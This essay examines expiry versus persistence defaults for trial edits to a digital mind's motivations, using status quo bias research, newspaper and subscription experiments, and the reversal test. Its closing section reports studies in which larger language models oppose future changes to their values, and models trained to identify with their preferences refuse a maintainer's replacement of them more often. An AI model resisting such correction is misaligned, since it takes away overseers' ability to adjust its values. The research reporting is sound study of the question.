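# Trial periods, expiry and default reversion for edits to a digital mind's motivations

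## Motivational edits and the two defaults

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an emulation, which is a working computer model of a particular human brain, or an artificial system that isn't copied from a brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and people disagree about whether any existing AI system has wants or interests of its own. The subject still has a literature because software differs from a brain in a way that would matter to a digital mind. Whoever controls the software can copy it, save it and alter it, and could therefore change what the mind wants.

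A motivational edit is a deliberate change to what a mind wants or values, or to what motivates it, rather than to what it knows or can do. A careful mind would probably try an edit out before deciding to keep it. Someone then has to decide what happens if the trial ends and nobody acts. Under an expiry default, the edit lapses unless someone explicitly decides to keep it; under a persistence default, it stays unless someone undoes it. The choice of default makes little difference when the reviewer is attentive and sure of what she wants. It starts to matter when she is busy or unsure, or when the edit has changed the reviewer herself.

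Writers define "digital mind" differently. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert forecasts, Caviola and Saad (2025) counted any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations, and excluded all others. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a less demanding definition and notes that such minds might lack many conscious experiences and still have strong desires. Desire is the relevant feature here, because the question of editing a mind's wants arises for any mind that has wants and interests of its own.

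### Why motives could become editable

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several ways to turn a brain into a program. In one, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a model that simulates how neurons behave. In another, tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and replace them one at a time. Chalmers separates the question of whether the resulting mind would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. He leans towards the view that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a good enough upload would be conscious, but he has no settled view on identity. A mind can face a decision about its own wants before either question is answered, though identity becomes relevant again when somebody proposes to restore an old copy.

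Making an upload might require little understanding of how a brain works. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which an engineer can do without understanding the program. Hanson argued that, with some extra wiring, the whole state of an uploaded brain could be cheaply "read out" and "written in". This would allow an upload to be backed up or copied, and the copies would start out identical and drift apart as their experiences differed.

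Editing a motive is harder than copying a mind, because someone has to find the part of the mind's state that carries the motive. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of brain emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) assumes that brains stay poorly understood and that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond "a limited set of tweaks". But he considers motives among the likelier targets for such tweaks. He thinks ems would rarely lose a large human capacity altogether and would more probably have weaker inclinations, for instance towards art, sex or parenting.

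In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect deeper access. They write that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems, and they see benefits in this, including help in breaking unwanted habits, steadier commitments and a greater capacity to enjoy life. They disagree with Hanson about how far such edits can reach, but even his limits allow a control that turns down one inclination.

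Today's language models offer a partial analogue. Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to its internal state while it runs. *EasySteer* (2025) gives the basic formula as h′ = h + αv, where h is the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text, v is a direction that stands for a concept such as honesty or refusal, and α sets the strength. Positive values of α enhance the concept and negative values suppress it. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) covers the use of these methods on personality traits such as extraversion.

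*Steer2Edit* (2026) comes closer to the question of defaults. It makes vectors by subtracting the average internal activity on one set of responses from the average on a contrasting set. The same vectors are then either added while the model runs or used to guide edits to its components. Engineers therefore already have one kind of intervention that ends when somebody stops applying it and another that lasts until somebody reverses it. The comparison with motivational edits is limited, because none of this work needs the model to have wants of its own. Steering is also erratic enough that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is devoted to its failures.

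### What an edit can change

A hypothetical emulated translator badly wants recognition. She checks several times an hour whether anyone has praised her work, refuses anonymous jobs she would otherwise enjoy, and has lately begun to resent a colleague who won a prize. She decides to reduce the desire to about a third of its strength for a ninety-day trial. Her skills, memories and liking for the work are to stay the same.

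Florentin Koch's classification in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) helps identify what she has changed. Koch separates the rules that govern how a system functions, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria by which the system selects or judges a change. In simplified form, R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W), where the mechanism M produces the new rule from the old rule R, given the criterion N and the state of the world W. Koch writes about cognitive rules, such as learned associations and strategies for switching between tasks. Applying the scheme to desires is an adaptation, but it fits them fairly well.

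An edit to a single desire changes R. The translator wants recognition less, and her other desires form and fade as before. An edit to the way her desires are regulated changes M, or one of the higher rules that control the lower ones. She could arrange that praise no longer increases her appetite for praise, or that the wish for recognition always gives way when a deadline is near. Such an edit also shapes desires she forms later. An edit to her standard changes N. She first sought to change her motivations because she thought it a fault to depend so much on other people's opinion. After an edit to N, she might no longer think it a fault, or might think it a much worse one.

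These changes can look alike from the outside, since in each case the translator stops checking for praise. Koch proposes a transfer test to tell a local change from a structural one. A local change should alter what was learned but leave the way she learns roughly as it was, whereas a structural change should show up across several different tasks. The translator could take up chess and see whether she develops a taste for winning at the usual pace. If she does, the edit was probably local.

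A desire's name does not determine the level at which it works. Koch illustrates this with an example from therapy, the belief that worrying protects the worrier. A patient who revises this belief changes a strategy for regulating thought, but the revision reaches the evaluative level only if the patient had been using the belief to select other revisions. Similarly, if the translator has been relying on applause to judge which changes in herself were improvements, turning down her desire for recognition also disturbs her standard for judging them, even though she meant to change only that desire.

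At that level a trial runs into what Koch calls the evaluative lock. If a change to a criterion is approved under the old criterion, the old one is still the final standard. If it is approved under some other criterion, someone has to specify that criterion and how it relates to the old one. A copyable system can test the change in isolation and judge the outcome from its earlier standpoint. Koch counts this as one way for a criterion to evolve, but the verdict is still relative to that earlier standpoint. The problem remains hypothetical for machines, as Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own standard.

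Koch cautions that a model altered by an outside trainer has not modified itself. The translator chose her edit. If an employer had reduced her desire for recognition overnight, that would have been a different act, even if the resulting mind were identical. The mind's consent therefore matters before any default does. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent would not reliably protect the interests of AIs, even very capable ones, particularly if someone has engineered that consent. A trial period lets a mind that consented in advance decide again after experiencing the edit.

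### Reversion and full rollback

An edit can end in two ways. Reversion restores the earlier motivations but keeps the memories formed since the edit. Full rollback restores the whole mind from a saved copy, erasing everything since that copy was made.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's essay *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes such a loss. Shriya, a conscious AI person, dies in a parachuting accident in August and is restored from a backup made in March. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake her knitting course. In July she had promised to give lectures in China, but the restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads the trip. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should keep such a promise if the backup was five months old but not if it was five years old, which would make death a matter of degree.

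A rollback on day ninety would erase the translator's memories of the books she finished and the people she met, along with what she learned from the trial. She would wake with the old craving and no memory of why she had rejected the edit, and she might well order it again unless someone else had kept a record.

The same distinction appears in fiction. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015) is a mock manual dated 2040, written in the voice of an emulated man who lets strangers run copies of him on certain terms. Users may edit a running copy if he agrees beforehand, or if a recognised third party confirms that editing him without consent is the least bad option. A separate entry covers rolling him back, which amounts to deleting the active copy and requires his prior consent. The two entries show how different the operations look to the one who undergoes them, though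 a story is no evidence about what minds would accept.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle to either rollback or reversion. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least once every five minutes of an em's subjective time. A rollback writes an old state back in, which takes no understanding of its contents. Reversion is much harder, because it must put one motive back into a mind that has kept learning in the meantime, and memories formed under the edit may preserve some of its effect. Restoring a whole person might therefore become possible well before restoring a single desire. Until reversion worked dependably, the saved copy would serve as a fallback, and the trial would be riskier than the word "trial" suggests. LoadBear's clan keeps his untouched first state for a related reason, in case some modification turns out to be incompatible with a better one developed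 later.

Both defaults concern reversion. When an edit lapses, the translator gets her old appetite for recognition back and keeps her ninety days.

### The two defaults, defined

Suppose a mind installs an edit on day 0 and the trial ends on day T. A reviewer can then reaffirm the edit, revert it or do nothing. Reaffirming keeps the edit and reverting ends it under either default, so the defaults differ only if the reviewer does nothing. In that case, the expiry default makes the edit lapse and the earlier motivations return, while the persistence default keeps the edit in force unless someone later reverts it.

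Greg Egan's 1990 short story "Axiomatic" has an early version of expiry. Its characters buy brain implants that install a belief or an attitude for a set time, "anything from an hour to infinity" (quoted in a Strange Horizons review). The narrator buys one that suspends his moral objection to killing for three days, commits the murder he has been planning, and afterwards misses the certainty enough to seek out another implant. The edit expired on schedule, but the time limit could not prevent the murder or stop him from renewing the edit.

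A design has to fix more than its default:

- the length of the trial, which for the translator is ninety days;
- the default at its end;
- the reviewer, who may be the edited mind, its earlier version running from a saved copy, or both;
- the cost of acting, which could be a moment's thought or could be a fee, a queue and a risky procedure;
- the number of renewals, that is, whether reaffirmation settles the matter for good or only buys another term, and how many terms there can be.

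These settings interact, so comparing defaults is of little use unless the other settings are specified too. An expiry default is a mild rule if there is only one review and reaffirming the edit is free and instant. If there is a review every week and a fee each time, the same default comes close to a ban on lasting edits.

Several other rules resemble the two defaults and do different work.

| Rule | When the decision falls | What follows if nobody acts |
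|---|---|---|
| Expiry default | At the end of the trial | The edit lapses |
| Persistence default | At the end of the trial | The edit stays |
| Waiting period | Before installation | The edit goes in or is dropped, depending on the rule |
| Standing right to undo | At any time after installation | The edit stays |
| Active choice | At the end of the trial | The decision is still owed |

A waiting period gives the translator time to think about an edit before it is made, which guards against haste but doesn't let her experience wanting less recognition. Under a standing right to undo, the edit stays if nobody acts, as it does under the persistence default, but there is no set date for a review. This right can be combined with either default, so the translator might still be able to undo an edit a year after reaffirming it on day ninety. Active choice requires an explicit answer and sets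 no default outcome. However, some state has to hold until the reviewer answers, and if no answer comes, that state becomes a default in practice.

No published work seems to have compared the two defaults for edits to a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman come nearest. Their suggested safeguards include letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto a modification after observing its effects, a role that a 1998 proposal had already given to a backup. They do not say what should happen if the saved state never answers. They also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. That advice somewhat favours expiry, though they do not mention it, and they offer all their propositions very tentatively. Most of the evidence for either default has to come from people and legislatures, and each use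 of it needs an argument that it applies to a mind that can edit itself.

### When the default makes no difference

A reviewer who is attentive, has a settled preference and can act without effort will end up with the motivations she prefers under either default. If she prefers to keep the edit, she reaffirms it under the expiry default and leaves it alone under the persistence default. If she prefers her old motivations, she lets the edit lapse under the expiry default and reverts it under the persistence default.

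A little algebra shows how much has to hold for this to work. Let k be the share of cases in which the reviewer prefers keeping the edit strongly enough to act on it, and r the share in which she prefers reverting it strongly enough to act. Let a be the chance that she notices the deadline and is able to act, and assume that a does not depend on which way she leans or on which default applies. Under the expiry default an edit survives only if she acts to save it, so the chance of survival is a × k. Under the persistence default it survives unless she acts to end it, so the chance is 1 − a × r. The gap between the two designs is therefore

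1 − a × (k + r).

The gap closes only when a and k + r are both 1, meaning that the reviewer is always attentive and always has a preference worth acting on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred minds try an edit like the translator's. Sixty want to keep it, twenty-five want their old motives back, and fifteen do not care enough to do anything. Suppose four in five of those with a reason to act do so. The expiry default then leaves forty-eight edits in force and the persistence default leaves eighty, because the fifteen who do not care lose the edit under expiry and keep it under persistence. Twelve minds lose an edit they wanted under expiry, while five keep an edit they did not want under persistence. If the sixty and the twenty-five were swapped, expiry would lead to five mistakes and persistence to twelve. Which default does less damage depends on how many edits turn out well and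 how bad each kind of mistake is.

Inattention is the simplest way for the equivalence to fail. The translator may be in the middle of a long book on day ninety, and people often leave a default alone just because they are busy. With repeated reviews, she becomes more likely to lose an edit she wants under the expiry default, but also more likely to remove one she doesn't want under the persistence default. If she has a nine in ten chance of attending to each review, independently of the others, an edit she wants has only about a 59 per cent chance of lasting through five reviews under expiry. An unwanted edit lasts through five reviews under persistence only if she misses all of them, which has a one in a hundred thousand chance of happening.

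A reviewer acts only when the result is worth more to her than the trouble of acting, so if her preference is slight, even a modest fee will deter her and the default will take effect. Reaffirming an edit may take one click, while reverting it requires a procedure with some risk to her memories. In that case, edits that the reviewer mildly regrets will remain in place under the persistence default, and making reaffirmation even easier would not change that.

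Even when acting takes no effort, the two defaults are not equivalent if the reviewer is indifferent. If the translator finds life with less need for recognition neither better nor worse, she has no reason to act, and the default determines the outcome. That may be harmless, since neither outcome matters more to her. It is less harmless if she is undecided, because she may care a great deal and not know it yet. A preference can also shift towards whichever outcome looks like the status quo, in which case the default helps form the preference that was supposed to make it irrelevant.

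A reviewer may also be unable to act. Somebody may have paused the translator on day ninety, or she may lack access to the tools that would change her. Or she may be awake but unfit to judge. Under LoadBear's terms, only a competent mind's consent counts, and nobody may get him drunk and hold him to what he agreed. An edit can also cause this incapacity. Koch notes that altering the mechanism by which a system revises its rules can impair its ability to detect or correct later changes, so an edit that deep might disable the reviewer it depends on.

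In the remaining condition, the edit changes the wish to act, either strengthening or weakening it. Reducing the translator's desire for recognition, for example, might also reduce her drive, so that she cares less about how her work is going, about deadlines, and about the review itself. Such an edit tends to lapse under the expiry default and stay under the persistence default. The two designs differ most in this case, and expiry is clearly better if the edit was not meant to make her listless.

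Bostrom and Shulman worry about the other direction. They describe users who fail to foresee the drawbacks of a motivational change and then refuse to reverse it because their new motives lead them to protect it. If the edit had made the translator proud of needing nobody's approval, on day ninety she would promptly reaffirm it under the expiry default and decline to revert it under the persistence default. Both designs would again have the same result: the edit would remain, though the woman who ordered the trial might have refused it. Neither default protects against such an edit while the edited mind is the only reviewer.

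## Inertia and status quo bias

Suppose the translator's trial ran under a persistence default, and on day two hundred she still has the edit. The reason may be inertia, if she decided weeks ago to undo it and never got round to it. It may be status quo bias, if she thinks it better to want less recognition partly because that is how she now is. Or it may be a reasoned preference for the present state, if she compared the two ways of living, counted the trouble and risk of going back, and concluded that she should stay. An observer who sees only that the edit is still there can't tell which reason applies.

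Inertia, status quo bias and reasoned preference call for different treatment. A reminder helps with inertia, because she already knows what she wants. It does little about status quo bias, which affects the preference itself. A reasoned preference needs no remedy. A default does the most harm when she prefers something else but inertia keeps her from acting on that preference.

"Status quo" can also mean either the state she is in now or the state that will follow if she does nothing. At the end of a trial, both are the edited state if the default is persistence. If the default is expiry, she is in the edited state, but doing nothing brings the old motives back. In most studies of status quo bias the two meanings coincide, so their results carry over more easily to persistence than to expiry.

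### Evidence for a bias towards the present state

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the standard experiments, in which 486 students answered a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student has inherited money and must choose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In other versions, much of the inheritance is already in one of these investments, and the student is told that moving it would cost almost nothing. Each of the four options was the existing investment in a different version, and no student saw two versions of the same question.

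Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that students were more likely to choose an option when it was already in place. Extrapolating, they estimated that if two options were equally popular when presented neutrally, 59 per cent of people would choose whichever was the status quo. With four equally popular options, the share choosing the one in place would rise from 25 to 38.5 per cent. The bias was weaker when students had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans each, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

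If this effect held for digital minds, it would sway about nine in every hundred of those evenly torn between keeping and reverting an edit. That is modest, and the effect would be smaller for minds with a clear preference.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that sticking with a choice does not by itself show bias, because people may still like what they chose. To test for bias, they compared people making a decision for the first time with people who already had a position. In one exercise, students leased aircraft for an airline over two years. When conditions were good in the first year, 87 per cent chose a large fleet. When conditions were bad in the first year and good in the second, only 66 per cent chose a large fleet in the second year. The students who had started with small fleets kept them smaller than the conditions warranted. Other versions of the exercise gave weaker results,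 and in one the differences were slightly in the opposite direction.

Harvard's health plans allowed the same comparison with real decisions. New employees were choosing a plan for the first time, while long-standing employees could switch every year. In each of four age groups, long-standing employees were at least twice as likely as new ones to be in the old Blue Cross plan. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33 per cent of long-standing employees had it, against 12 per cent of new ones. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that employees would have had to switch about ten times as often for the two groups to have similar plans. The one exception came when Blue Cross offered a cheaper version of its own plan. Hundreds of members moved to it within a year, so people who would not consider an unfamiliar plan were willing to change to a familiar one.

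Members of a large American retirement scheme for teachers seemed even more reluctant to change. Only 28 per cent of those surveyed had ever changed how they divided their contributions between two funds, although changing was free. But new members divided their money in much the same way as old ones, so their persistence was not clear evidence of bias. Similarly, if most minds kept their edits for years, we could infer little from that alone about whether the default had biased them.

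The comparison is hard to apply to an edited mind because a new employee starts without a health plan, whereas every version of the translator already has motives when she judges the edit. Her earlier version craves recognition, and her present version hardly cares about it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable power at a higher price and the other with less reliable power at a lower price. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the arrangement they had, and fewer than 6 per cent of each chose what the other group had. The two groups probably wanted similar things from an electricity supply, so bias is a natural explanation. If each version of the translator prefers her own state, bias is only one possible explanation, because the two versions want different things and each may be right by her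 own standard.

### Why people stay where they are

Samuelson and Zeckhauser sort the explanations into rational decision-making, mistaken perception and psychological commitment. The rational explanations are that the burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, the alternative may be uncertain, or working out which option is better may take more effort than the improvement is worth. All of these could apply to the translator, since reversion is delicate and a small improvement would not justify much risk to her memories.

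Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is the best-known of the mistaken perceptions. Before the edit, the translator would count the pleasure of being praised as something she stood to lose, and on day ninety she would count her new calm as something she stood to lose. She would therefore tend to favor whichever state she was already in, even though the trade-off is the same. Her attachment to the edited state could also grow during the trial.

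Unlike loss aversion, regret depends on whether the person acted. People tend to regret a bad result more when it follows from something they did than from something they left alone. Under the expiry default, keeping the edit requires an act, so if the translator reaffirms it and later suffers for it, she would probably blame herself more than if she had let it lapse and suffered for that. Under the persistence default, reverting requires the act, so fear of regret discourages her from reverting. Loss aversion could therefore favour keeping the edit under either default, while fear of regret would favour keeping it under persistence and letting it lapse under expiry.

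Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, but Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He also discusses the view that it is reasonable to give extra weight to valuable things because they already exist. The translator's hunger for recognition may have made her a better translator, and she could reasonably hesitate to give it up for something only slightly better. But this argument does not clearly support either default, because it would favour keeping the old desire before the edit and the calmer state afterwards, provided both were worth having.

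### The two defaults in a newspaper trial

The closest test of an expiry default against a persistence default comes from newspaper subscriptions. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, worked with a large European newspaper that showed trial offers to about 1.4 million readers between May and August 2018. Some offers renewed automatically into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled. Others ended automatically unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99. The researchers assigned the offers at random and followed subscriptions until April 2020.

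Readers gave the same information to sign up for each offer, and after the trial they could subscribe at the same prices, €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99. (A technical error let one of the eight groups sign up without payment details, and the main analysis leaves that group out.) The offers otherwise differed only in the effort needed to renew or cancel. Renewing took a click, while cancelling meant telephoning, writing or using a contact page. The experiment therefore compared expiry with easy reaffirmation against persistence with a somewhat awkward exit.

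The default affected behaviour before any trial ended. During the trial period, 35 per cent fewer readers took out any subscription if their offer renewed automatically. Many evidently foresaw that they might fail to cancel, so they did not subscribe.

After the trials ended, the pattern reversed for a while. Readers offered automatic renewal spent 20 to 38 per cent more days subscribed in the early months, even though fewer of them had signed up. By the end of the first year, the readers offered automatic cancellation were ahead again, and by the twentieth month their lead was statistically significant. Over the whole period, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed at any point by 23 per cent.

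Most of the extra subscriptions were of little use to the people paying for them. Miller and colleagues looked at readers who had taken a two-week trial for €0.99. About half of those still subscribed afterwards through automatic renewal visited the site at least once in the next two weeks, compared with 91 per cent of those who had actively renewed.

The researchers fitted a model in which some readers always act on their wishes and others, the inert ones, often fail to. Inert readers who wanted to cancel had an 81 to 85 per cent chance of not doing so in any given month. At 85 per cent, more than a third of unwanted subscriptions would still be running after six months and about one in seven after a year. But between 83 and 92 per cent of inert readers knew they were inert, and took an automatically renewing trial only if the offer was good enough to make up for the risk of paying too long.

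Digital minds with similar foresight might respond in the same way. If the translator knows that she puts off unpleasant procedures, a persistence default gives her a reason not to try the edit. An expiry default makes the trial safer to begin, so it might lead to more experiments with motives, including some successful ones that a cautious mind would never have tried under persistence. Counting how many completed trials end in a kept edit would miss this effect, because it would leave out the minds that refused the trial.

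Miller and colleagues also found signs that the automatic-renewal offer permanently put some readers off the newspaper, an effect they call "spite". A mind that chooses its own default has nobody to resent, but if an employer or a software company set the default, the mind might distrust every later offer from the same source.

The researchers estimated that the four-week trial itself led only about 0.1 per cent of those who took it to value the newspaper enough to keep paying full price. This need not be discouraging for trials of motivational edits, because the newspaper's readers had little left to learn. They could already see free articles, and many had read enough to reach the paywall. The translator, however, has never lived with a weak desire for recognition, so her ninety days could teach her much more.

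The newspaper study also makes expiry look better than it might be for an edited mind, because in its model readers always renew a subscription they want. That is reasonable for a newspaper, since a reader whose access has lapsed hits the paywall and is prompted to renew. A lapsed edit brings no such prompt. The translator's craving returns, and she may no longer see why she should have renewed, so she could lose an edit she valued without missing it.

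### What replaced payment cards reveal

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used a payment card network's records to measure inattention among subscribers to ten American services. When a card expires or its owner loses it, the subscriber usually has to enter new card details or the subscription ends. Replacing a card thus briefly turns a persistence default into something like an expiry default, at a time the subscriber didn't choose.

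In an ordinary month, the services lost about two per cent of their original subscribers. Around a card replacement, the monthly loss rose to about eight per cent. The increase appeared in all ten services, though its size varied a good deal.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how often subscribers consider their subscriptions when nothing prompts them. In a model where inattention causes all the inertia, the average chance was 0.18 a month, or one real decision every five or six months. Estimates for individual services ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. The average is close to the newspaper result, where an inert reader had a 15 to 19 per cent monthly chance of carrying out a wish to cancel. The card data cannot rule out that the trouble of switching causes the inertia, and the researchers fitted a second model on that assumption. They think inattention is probably the larger factor.

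These figures indicate how much a default could affect the outcome. In the earlier illustration of 100 minds, 60 wanted to keep the edit and 25 wanted to revert it. Suppose only 18% of the minds with a reason to act did so, rather than 80%. The expiry default would then leave about 11 edits in force, and 49 minds would lose an edit they wanted. The persistence default would leave about 95 in force, including about 20 that the minds didn't want.

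That comparison is too harsh on expiry in one respect, because the 0.18 applies to months without a prompt and a trial with a fixed end could include one. The comparison also covers only a single month. Under persistence, an unwanted edit can be removed in any later month, and if the chance is 18 per cent each month, only about nine per cent of unwanted edits would survive a year. Wanted edits that lapsed under expiry would come back only if the restored mind still wanted to reinstall them.

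Inattention raised the services' revenue by 87 per cent on average, compared with what fully attentive subscribers would have paid. Einav and colleagues also simulated requiring subscribers to make an active choice every six months, which removed 45 per cent of that excess. In the model based on switching costs, ending subscriptions by default every six months removed 48 per cent.

The newspaper experiment exposes a limit of the simulation, which takes the people who subscribed as given and so leaves out those whom automatic renewal had already driven away. Also, not every lapse reflects a considered rejection. Across all the card data, about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more eventually returned to the same service. Some of those people had probably just changed their minds, but others may have let a subscription they wanted lapse.

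### Whether the effect of a default lasts

Far more workers join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically, and this used to be the most striking evidence for the power of defaults. Recent work finds a smaller effect on saving in the long run. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, across nine American workplace plans, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases in contributions added 0.3 per cent. The effects were small partly because workers changed jobs, withdrew money when they left, and opted out of the increases. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds that workers who had not been automatically enrolled tended to make up the difference by saving more later.

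Together with the reversal in the newspaper experiment, this suggests that early results can exaggerate a default's effect. People follow their own preferences more as they get more chances to act on them. With edits, though, this happens only if the original preference survives. A worker who wants to save more will still want to under any pension plan, but the translator's wish to have her old motives back may fade as she settles into the new ones, and then more time would not correct the mistake. The saving studies are therefore more reassuring about edits that leave a mind's judgement alone, such as a slightly reduced appetite for praise, than about edits that change what it thinks worth wanting.

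Other evidence suggests that people facing large decisions are too slow to change. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people who were stuck on a decision to let a coin toss settle it. On important matters such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, people whose coin landed on change were more likely to make the change, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin landed on staying as they were. Because the toss was random, the result does not simply reflect happier people being more willing to change.

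The volunteers all started out undecided, and their happiness was self-reported, so the study doesn't show that someone content with her motives ought to alter them. For a mind that has been wavering for months, however, it is a reason to try the edit. It is weaker evidence about whether to keep the edit, because by day ninety the translator is already living with the change, and going back would be a change too.

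### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test, which a reviewer could use to check whether status quo bias is shaping her own judgement. They designed it for ethical debates about human enhancement, especially about raising intelligence, but they say it also applies to an individual's decisions about her own interests.

The test works on anything that can be increased or decreased. When someone thinks an increase would be bad, we ask her whether a decrease would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to the view that the present level is better than the levels on either side. That is possible, but only a few of the levels a quantity could have will be better than their neighbours, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. Unless she can explain why it is, she has reason to suspect status quo bias.

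Suppose the translator is still deciding whether to begin the trial, and a friend tells her that caring less about recognition would make her life worse. She asks whether caring more would make it better. The friend says no, that would be unbearable. The friend then has to explain why the translator's present craving, which makes her check for praise several times an hour, is about right.

The friend might have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord consider several ways of meeting the challenge:

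- Evolution may have tuned the trait. A human appetite for recognition presumably helped our ancestors get along in small groups. An emulated translator with an audience of millions lives in very different conditions, so for her this argument is weak. It has no direct application to a mind that did not evolve, though its designers may have tuned its motives with care.
- The transition may cost more than the new level is worth. An edit might disturb her work for months, or make her a stranger to old colleagues.
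- The change may be risky, with a small likely gain and a large possible loss. A dependable way to undo the edit weakens this argument, because it limits the loss.
- A very large change may replace the person who was supposed to benefit. This is a stronger objection to rewriting most of what someone cares about than to reducing one desire.

The test is less decisive for big changes, as Bostrom and Ord note. The best level is unlikely to be very close to the present one, but it might well fall within a wide range around it. The translator plans a big change, cutting her desire to about a third of its present level. Her friend could consistently hold that a third is too little, that double is too much, and that the best level is a little below the present one. It would be fairer to ask about a tenth less and a tenth more.

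On day ninety, the test also applies to the edit itself. If the translator now thinks that caring either more or less than she does would be worse, she has to explain why a third, which she picked before experiencing it, turned out to be right. "I've got used to it" might fairly explain why another change would be disruptive, but it would not show that she would have chosen this level from a neutral position.

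### The double reversal test

The second procedure is for someone who can answer the first, for example by pointing to the difficulty of the transition. Bostrom and Ord introduce it with a story in which a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they ever were. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. People who refuse to do so are accepting the higher intelligence, which makes it hard to explain why raising intelligence would have been bad without the poison.

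A version for the translator could go as follows:

1. She thinks that both raising and lowering her desire for recognition would make her life worse.
2. She has to move to a platform that ranks every translator in public by the hour, and she knows it would triple her craving. Would she accept an edit that cuts the craving to a third, so that she stays as she is? Suppose she would.
3. Years later the platform drops its rankings. If she does nothing, the pressure will go, the edit will remain, and she will want recognition a third as much as she used to. Would she now have the edit removed to get the old level back?
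4. If she would not, she has a strong reason to think that the edit would have been good for her even without the rankings.

If she would choose to remove it, her preference for the old level has passed a fair test. The test does not always favour change. In Bostrom and Ord's example of making everyone four inches taller, people could reasonably choose to keep the current average height at every step, because buildings, clothes and vehicles suit it.

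The method separates two meanings of "status quo". At the second step, keeping things as they are means acting to hold the level steady, while at the third it means doing nothing and letting the level fall. The defaults at the end of a trial separate these meanings in the same way, which suggests a simpler check for day ninety. A reviewer could ask herself whether she would take the trouble to reaffirm the edit if it were about to lapse, and whether she would take the trouble to revert it if it were about to become permanent. A reviewer with a settled view of the edit says yes to exactly one of these. If she says no to both, she is either close to indifferent, put off by the effort of acting, or swayed by the default.

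In both tests, the reviewer judges what would be better by the values she has at the time, so neither test can correct for an edit that changed those values. If the edit has made her despise ambition, she may consistently hold that her old level of ambition was too high and that a level even lower than her current one would be better. She would pass the reversal test because she favours a change in one direction, but her earlier version would still have grounds to object.

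### Would a digital mind behave this way?

An emulation would probably inherit loss aversion and fear of regret if they come from the way human brains evaluate options, and someone who had only copied the brain would not know how to remove them. Inattention is easier to deal with because much of it comes from a person's circumstances. An emulation could arrange to have its work interrupted on day ninety and, given enough computing power, could pause its other tasks until it had answered.

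A designed mind might have no trouble with attention. Its makers could give it a schedule it never forgets and make each review take very little computing time. The parts of the subscription studies that depend on forgetting would then barely apply to it. The difficulty of reversion would remain, and status quo bias might too. People cannot avoid the bias just by learning about it, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser could suggest little beyond urging decision-makers to weigh every option evenly. Whether a designed mind shared the bias would depend on how it was made, and a mind trained on human writing could pick up human patterns of choice.

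In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, so they were more inclined than people to endorse doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a digital mind with these biases reviewed edits to its own motivations, it would give extra weight to whichever outcome required no action, and perhaps to whichever outcome a "no" would produce.

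Other researchers have asked models about changes to their own values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models a long series of choices between two possible states of the world and had them answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the order swapped, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference. The larger models' choices were more consistent, with fewer cases of preferring one state to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. These models were also more opposed to having their values changed in the future.

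Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, looked at one possible source of that opposition. They trained five open models on short question-and-answer exchanges about what the word "I" refers to, which contained no wishes, value judgements or plans. One version of each model learned to identify with its preferences, another with its goal, and others with its trained weights, its running process or its model family. The researchers then described a maintainer who proposed to replace one of these things while leaving everything else, including performance, the same.

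Models trained to identify with their preferences refused to have those preferences replaced 24 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Models trained to identify with their goal refused a new one 8 points more often. In most cases, the trained models became more willing to let the maintainer replace things they had not learned to identify with, so the training did not make them more resistant to change in general.

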